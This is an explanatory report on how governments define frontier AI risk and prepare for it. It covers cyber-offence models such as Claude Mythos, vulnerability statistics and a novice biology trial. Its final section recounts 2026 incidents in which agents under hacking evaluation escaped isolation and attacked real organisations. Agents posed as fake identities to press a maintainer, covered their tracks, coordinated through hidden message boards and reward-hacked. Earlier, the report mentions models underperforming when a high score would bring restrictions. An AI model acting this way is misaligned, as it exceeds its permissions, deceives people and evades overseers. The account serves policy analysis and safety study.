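# How national governments define and prepare for the risks of frontier AI

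## What governments mean by frontier AI and its risks

Governments use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas most earlier AI did one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Since 2023 governments have founded institutes to test these models, written laws for their developers and begun to plan for emergencies involving them. Most of this work addresses two dangers, which are people misusing the models' output and systems acting in ways that nobody authorised.

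Most states are preparing for AI systems that they did not build and cannot inspect without the developer's help. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025. American institutions accounted for 59 of those models, Chinese institutions for 35 and the rest of the world for 13.

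### How a model becomes an agent

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start its training with enormous quantities of text, images and other data, a stage that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a computer can check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because a model's abilities come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, developers learn what it can do largely by trying it.

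Generative AI produces new content, such as text, code, images or molecular designs. An AI system's autonomy is how much it does between human checks. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with little human involvement.

Developers can turn a generative model into an agent by surrounding it with extra software, known as scaffolding, which connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a program that runs code. The user states a goal. The model generates a plan and a first command, the scaffolding executes the command and feeds the result back as new input, and the model generates the next command. The loop runs until the task is complete or something stops it. The model is still only generating output, but some of that output takes effect without anyone reading it first. If a chatbot writes a faulty command to delete files, the user has a chance to notice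 before running it, whereas an agent may run it immediately. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

That case appears in Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report also gives an idea of how fast agents have improved. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By November, Qiao and colleagues had to add a footnote to the equivalent chart, noting that METR, which makes the measurements, regards estimates beyond 16 hours as highly uncertain. The chart uses a looser standard, success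 in half of all attempts, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

### Three definitions, and the alternative of counting computation

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a common description of the AI "frontier" at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow AI, meaning AI for one specific purpose, if its capabilities could cause harm.

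Which models count as frontier AI depends on what "today's" means. If it refers to November 2023, many later models qualify, including ones that anyone can download and run. If it refers to the current date, only a handful of leading models qualify at any moment, and a model drops out of the category when a better one appears, even though it is no less dangerous. Governments generally use the term in the second sense, which is well suited to watching for new abilities but less suited to tracking old ones as they spread.

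Bengio and colleagues mostly write about "general-purpose AI" and treat frontier AI as its particularly capable end. Their definition has no separate clause for narrow systems, but it does cover some of them. For example, they count models that predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. Qiao and colleagues give the broadest definition. They include models at the limit of capability in general or specialised fields, as well as the agents, groups of cooperating agents and robots that run on them. They set no threshold for model size or training computation, and they hold that the boundary shifts with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings.

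Governments agreed to only one of the three texts, the Bletchley Declaration. The expert advisers for Bengio's report came from lists proposed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but the report does not bind those countries or organisations. The World Internet Conference authors state that they represent no country's position.

Legislators have often preferred to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; the European Union's AI law uses a compute threshold. A definition based on capability covers several things that this measure misses. One is improvement after the main training run, when developers refine the model or let it use more computation while it works on an answer. Bengio and colleagues identify this as a growing source of progress. Another is distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating the outputs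 of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Specialised biological models can be worrying even at modest size. Training compute also doesn't reflect which systems a model is connected to, such as a company's payment system.

Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody can yet measure the resulting model's capabilities. A compute threshold therefore covers large models that no one outside the company has tested, and those whose test results understate their abilities. It also covers large models that turn out to be mediocre, which is a nuisance for their developers but a tolerable error for a regulator. Officials should probably use computation to choose whose models to examine, then base any further action on what those models can do.

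### Kinds of risk

The governments at the Bletchley summit named two sources of danger, intentional misuse and unintended "issues of control", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three categories, as is now common.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose using an AI system. It ranges from fraud and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunction covers unintended failures, most of them mundane, such as invented legal citations, faulty code or bad medical advice. The most extreme is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The third group is wider social harms that arise from the technology's widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened independent judgement. Bengio and colleagues call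 these "systemic risks", which is confusing because European law uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this requires a system that can undermine oversight, tends to do so, and is deployed with the access and permissions to do harm. Their February assessment concluded that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence stopped before December 2025. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported accumulating cases of agents violating their instructions, and in November Qiao and colleagues cited incidents in which models had crossed the boundaries of a test and affected real systems. People regained control, so these cases do not meet the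 strict definition, but they make the February assessment a poor guide to the situation at the end of the year.

The line between misuse and loss of control can also blur, since a person might deliberately set a system up to escape oversight.

Only some of these risks count as national security matters. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes government tests in five areas: cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence over people. The National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies work with the institute, and the government funds research on loss of control. Sector regulators handle most everyday uses of AI, so the officials who deal with discrimination, privacy and employment are usually not the ones who deal with pathogens, even when the same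 model is involved.

### Why single these systems out

Governments already have laws on fraud, product safety and computer crime. The case for treating frontier AI separately runs roughly as follows.

1. Frontier systems are general. A safety rule for a medical device can start from what the device is for, but a frontier model has no fixed purpose and its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it.
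2. Their abilities are hard to predict. Developers do not know beforehand which abilities training will produce, and tests before release miss some of them. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.
3. They spread expertise. Knowledge that once took years of training becomes available to novices. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
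4. They act faster than people can check. An agent can take many steps before a supervisor reads the first, and where several agents work together, one agent's error becomes another's input.
5. Governments should therefore examine these systems before and after release and prepare for failures, instead of relying on laws that take effect once somebody has been hurt.

The first and fourth premises describe how the systems work and are hard to dispute. The third is weaker than it sounds, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still holds attackers back. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that some of the possible harms are too large or too permanent to learn from by experience. Otherwise the usual method of releasing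 a product, watching for trouble and correcting it would be enough. Given that assumption, officials face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, but proof may come too late if they wait for it.

### Two objections

Some critics think the whole approach starts from a mistaken picture of the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, named this view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". On this view, AI is powerful, but firms, armies and bureaucracies remain the ones who act, and they reorganise themselves around it over decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, compares it with the view that AI is mostly hype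 and the view that AI will lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people and possibly beyond their control. People who believe AI is mostly hype will think the danger of AI-assisted hacking is overrated, while those who expect superintelligence will want drastic regulation soon. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect defensive tools to spread and keep the problem manageable.

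The best reply is that slow adoption protects against some harms but not others. A hospital may need ten years to rebuild its work around AI, while a criminal needs only an account or a downloaded model. Autonomous systems are a harder case for the critics' opponents, because how much damage an agent can do depends on the permissions institutions grant it, as the normal-technology camp argues. But institutions have not been slow to grant them. The Federation of American Scientists paper recommends measures that make sense on any of the three views, including better testing, stronger defences and crisis planning. That approach seems right for most of what governments now do, but it would not settle whether to halt development, because the answer depends almost entirely on which view one accepts.

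Other critics accept that the technology is dangerous but object to the order of priorities. The United Nations panel describes harms that are already happening: sexual abuse material and deepfakes whose victims are mostly women and children, and chatbot flattery that has been linked to severe mental health crises and deaths. An OECD database compiled from news reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 passed the 2025 total, although some of the rise may reflect more reporting. These critics see the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues as an example of the problem, because it narrowed its scope to frontier risks and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, leaving them to other bodies such as the UN panel.

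Defenders point out that the Bletchley Declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". They add that frequency is a bad guide to harms that happen once. Qiao and colleagues account for both points by sorting situations by urgency and potential consequences. They recommend rapid containment for fraud that spreads quickly but does limited damage each time, and long observation and early adjustment for slow changes in education or employment. Where harm could come quickly, spread widely and prove hard to reverse, their priority is to assess the risk before deployment and stay ready to intervene afterwards, for instance by having a person take over or by rolling the system back. This answers the objection in principle, but they acknowledge that resources and public attention are limited. A ministry with a dozen technical specialists cannot put all of them on both problems.

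### Five tasks of preparation

Whatever the balance, the practical work comes down to five tasks.

Threat assessment is a government's judgement of which harms could occur, how likely they are and how severe they would be. A Federation of American Scientists paper borrows a formula from security analysis that combines threat (who might act and with what abilities), vulnerability (where systems and institutions are weak) and consequence (what would follow from a failure). AI can change all three at once by shortening an attacker's preparations, exploiting people's trust on a large scale and spreading a small breach across connected networks.

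The second task is testing, particularly dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recognised the importance of working together on testing. China, which had joined the main declaration, was not among them.

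Tests before release will miss some problems, so governments also need to monitor reports of incidents and near misses, and signs that capabilities are shifting, such as agents managing much longer tasks. A Federation of American Scientists publication recommends tying each indicator to a decision, so that someone acts when it crosses a threshold. To respond when prevention fails, officials must be able to find out what a system is doing, reach the people who run it, and have it restricted or shut down while other services keep working.

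All of this depends on institutional capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers and technical access that a government has. The United Nations panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand the changes under way, and that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Even government experts who test frontier models mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Qiao and colleagues surveyed 24 countries and found that institutions were more developed than the means of testing models or reporting incidents. A country may well have an office responsible for frontier AI before it has the people or information to do the job.

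## Claude Mythos and the misuse of generative models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eight days later two British ministers wrote to the country's business leaders about the model, and by June a US senator was describing its success against classified government systems.

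### What the model could do

Large programs always contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a machine, take it over or read its data. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and they call a way of using it an exploit.

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers,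 to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

Outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's claims at the time, and Anthropic also sells the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), where he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber security benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The two views are compatible, because finding a flaw and working out how to use it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. But if Schneier is right about finding flaws, withholding one model protected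 the public less than Anthropic implied.

### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. It also wanted time to develop safeguards that would detect and block dangerous outputs.

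Analysts expected the head start to be short. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says most assessments suggest that China either has similar models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which would put the end of the advantage around the end of 2026. By then Anthropic was itself widening access. On 6 October it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, covering newer models such as Mythos 5.1.

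### Official reactions from April to November

US officials learned of Claude Mythos from its developer, Anthropic, which said at the launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute ran its own tests, so ministers also had an assessment from outside the company.

The British government responded publicly on 15 April with *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, written by the technology secretary and the security minister (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models could now do work that used to require rare expertise. The institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The ministers added that OpenAI had expanded its own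 restricted cyber programme the previous evening, so the problem was not confined to one company.

The ministers followed this warning with modest requests. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre. They said they would recommend the same measures against traditional threats. This advice makes sense if AI mainly helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more often, but it is less adequate against a previously unknown flaw, because there is not yet a fix for companies to install.

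In the United States, Rosen and Covino wrote that the White House was already considering executive action and that Mythos had strengthened the case for it. An executive order followed on 2 June. That month Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the model had succeeded against classified systems, though some experts disputed his account. CSIS repeats a strong form of the claim, writing that the model "reportedly" proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours.

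The account is plausible in one respect, because classified networks run on software that is often related to the commercial and open-source programs in which the model had found old flaws. But "breaching" could mean several things. A model that starts with a foothold inside a copy of a network, with no one watching, has a far easier task than one that must get in from outside while defenders respond. The British tests set the easier task. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the tests could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Unless the starting access and the defences in the American case are known, it would be a mistake to treat the claim as evidence that an outsider with the model could have entered those systems.

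Financial authorities also had reason for concern, since banks depend on the same software as everyone else and one bank was a launch partner. In late November, the Bank of England flagged risks from frontier AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### How cheaper expertise changes an attack

These reactions reflect a worry that generative models reduce the skill, time and money an attack requires. Someone who could not write a working exploit can ask a model for one. A model can also search a program's code much faster than a specialist, who might need weeks, and a user can run many copies of the model at once.

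CSIS describes two ways this would increase attacks. Less sophisticated attackers would become more effective with technical help from a model, so more people could do serious damage. Skilled attackers would use groups of AI agents to attack more often and in more places at once. The second change matters most for organisations that have so far been too small to be worth attacking. An intrusion that takes weeks of expert labour is profitable only against a rich target, but if the labour is nearly free, a dental practice may be profitable too. Kendall and Jarvis accordingly warned companies "of every size, in every sector".

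Developers try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests and by filtering what users receive. Users sometimes find ways around these safeguards, and with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they can often remove them. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could therefore delay the spread of its abilities, but only until someone published the weights of a comparable model.

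The argument depends on the assumption that a lack of expertise limited attackers. If something else limited them, such as the difficulty of turning stolen data into money or of handling living cells, easier access to expertise would matter less. This is partly an empirical question, and some evidence on it emerged in 2026.

### More flaws, and how many attackers use

Software makers and researchers list newly disclosed vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 on 13 November. A separate tracker showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The increase was faster than forecasters had expected. *Rising CVEs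 in the AI epoch* (2026), published on 1 July by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, cited a projection of roughly 66,000 for the year, already 46% above the original forecast.

The same article pointed out that more known vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. A flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, and most are never exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, of which attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", The Next Web reported in July.

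These figures are useful, but a falling ratio does not necessarily mean that attackers are exploiting fewer flaws. Researchers who search for flaws in order to fix them add entries to the catalogue, which lowers the exploited share even if attackers are getting busier. In the first half of 2026, the ratio fell because published vulnerabilities rose 45% on the previous six months, while exploited ones rose 10%.

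The second half of the year may have been worse. If the 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of the total, there were about 35,000 new entries by the end of June, and almost two thirds of the 100,000 arrived after that. VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in November. That share of the 100,000 entries so far this year would be about 1,400 exploited flaws, although attackers may not have reached the newest ones yet.

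Google's analysts were less optimistic than Garrity even before the November count. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reported that exploitations had grown by almost 100%. The two firms may count different things over different periods. But when the total number of flaws doubles, a constant share of it doubles too, so the disagreement is partly about whether to emphasise the share of flaws exploited or the number.

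Neither number measures damage. Both count a flaw that a criminal uses once the same as one that exposes ten thousand companies to attack, and both leave out break-ins that use a stolen password.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders can use the same models, and there is good evidence that they do. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities multiple times faster than before. Once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, however capable their model. In the long run this could favour defenders, because a program has a finite number of flaws and its maintainers can look for them before release.

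The difficulty is the delay between finding a vulnerability and fixing it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers and used by companies and governments everywhere. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, so they can be compared with November's.

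| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled in five months, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. Many more candidate flaws were still waiting for review. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real. People have to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report. A maintainer then has to fix the code without breaking something else, and users are protected only once they install the patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged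 that human capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Glasswing has made maintainers' lives harder for little return. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the public ledger, compared with 629 listed as patched on Anthropic's dashboard. It also counted 1,654 duplicates. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's catalogue entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and knew of two that attackers had used.

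*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks the criticism against Anthropic's own numbers and finds it only partly justified. The dashboard covers open-source projects, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes could be most of the benefit, but outsiders cannot measure them.

The small number of exploited flaws is also ambiguous. The findings may have been unimportant, or Anthropic may have kept the details from attackers, as the scheme intended. The backlog is clearer evidence of risk, because another capable model could find each unpatched flaw. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before defenders have fully put AI-based protection in place. Governments can shorten that period by paying for reviewers and maintainers, which is probably a better use of money than building models.

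### The attack on Britain's benefits department

On Thursday 26 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. The following Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that scrutinises his work, that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack enabled by AI tools. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it ..."

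Downing Street was more careful, referring only to what the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government has not named a suspect, identified the agency that made the assessment, or explained whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the attack itself. Speed is suggestive evidence at best, since attackers have run automated programs for decades. AI involvement is therefore probable but unproven, and no public evidence links the attack to Mythos or any other particular model. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

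The department said it had no evidence so far that customer data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* reports that Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, while online services for pensions and personal independence payments stayed down.

Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and Burnham told the committee that there had been more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre stressed that these attacks were not using novel weaknesses. If so, the number of new vulnerabilities is a poor measure of the danger, and the routine advice in the April letter was largely right, because an attacker who can quickly try every known weakness against every organisation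 has little need for secret ones.

The government itself has struggled to follow that advice. In January it admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet a target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. In April ministers promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy "shortly". After repeated delays, officials intend to publish it on 9 December.

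### A laboratory test with 153 novices

Biological misuse raises the same worry, and Rosen and Covino expect biosecurity threats to emerge unless more safeguards are added. Laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, may still hold attackers back, but it is unclear how much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps with this work. In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

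The trial is better evidence than a model's score on a written biology exam, because it measures what people managed to do in a laboratory. It suggests that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from specialist advice.

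The trial used the models available in mid-2025, most of a year before Mythos Preview. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and the British ministers wrote in April that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. A health or security ministry that wants to rely on such trials would have to run them continually, and even then it would be judging current models by how earlier models performed.

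## Agents that acted beyond their instructions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers and one government institute discovered that AI agents they were running had attacked real people, companies and a government website. Most of the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability and were supposed to attack only simulated targets. Nobody had asked them to attack real ones, and in most cases nobody noticed for days or months.

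British ministers at first treated loss of control as a research question. In February an MP asked how the technology department defined the term. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in March in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously. By September Narayan was reporting a series of incidents to Parliament.

### Why autonomy is a separate concern from misuse

Most defences against misuse target the person who wants to do harm. A developer can check the customer's identity, close the account or train its model to refuse the request, and the police can threaten prosecution. These measures do little when an authorised user makes a legitimate request and the agent carries it out in a harmful way. The British government's idea of AI safety includes both problems. It covers harms "whether accidental or deliberate", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons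 Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

The dangers of misuse and autonomy also arise in different places. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps it away from criminals. But the agents in the 2026 incidents were running inside organisations that were entitled to use them, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Officials assess misuse by asking who might attack and with what skills, but to assess autonomy they need to know how many agents are running, what those agents can access and how often they exceed their instructions. Computer-crime law is also poorly suited to autonomous agents, since it generally depends on whether somebody meant to break in.

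The risk from agents that overstep their instructions overlaps with the risk from malicious users. Such an agent uses the same hacking skills a criminal would want, and potential victims protect themselves against both by fixing flaws and checking code from strangers. These incidents can reasonably be called industrial accidents when assigning responsibility, because people chose the agents' permissions and designed the tests, but their cause is different. Most industrial accidents follow from something breaking, whereas a capable agent can cause one by working well, because it keeps looking for ways around obstacles and some of the obstacles are safety measures. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. These incidents happened inside laboratories before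 the models were released, where a government that prepared only for malicious users would have little reason to look.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for testing. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, giving each agent a hacking challenge to solve on its own. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from the institute's other systems. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It wanted to measure what a skilled attacker could achieve with the models.

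On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before it was contained.

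A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

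In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent people deceptive messages, left instructions for other AI systems, and posted public offers to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

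The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The institute found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes. Such vigilance is weak protection when volunteer maintainers already have thousands of AI-generated reports to deal with.

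The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and a check that every task can be solved in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It asked METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, to review the incident independently.

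### Incidents at the developers

A larger incident happened at OpenAI earlier in July. The company was testing unreleased and released models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training runs in May and June had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. On 4 July, their activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but those in charge did not understand what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July, agents in the resumed tests had set up a new message board.

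On 11 and 12 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The week after the break-in, it announced that an autonomous agent system was responsible but that it did not know whose model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July and admitted it the next day.

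Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Many of the agents already had the correct answers but carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how an answer had been found. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack Hugging Face until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

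After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. In September it published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as their developer intended (Anthropic, 2026). In all four cases the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

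The most serious case again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task.

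Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### The breach of an Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing what should have been harmless research, unlike the agents in the hacking tests, which had been told to attack something. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events set out in documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and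 failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. It then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

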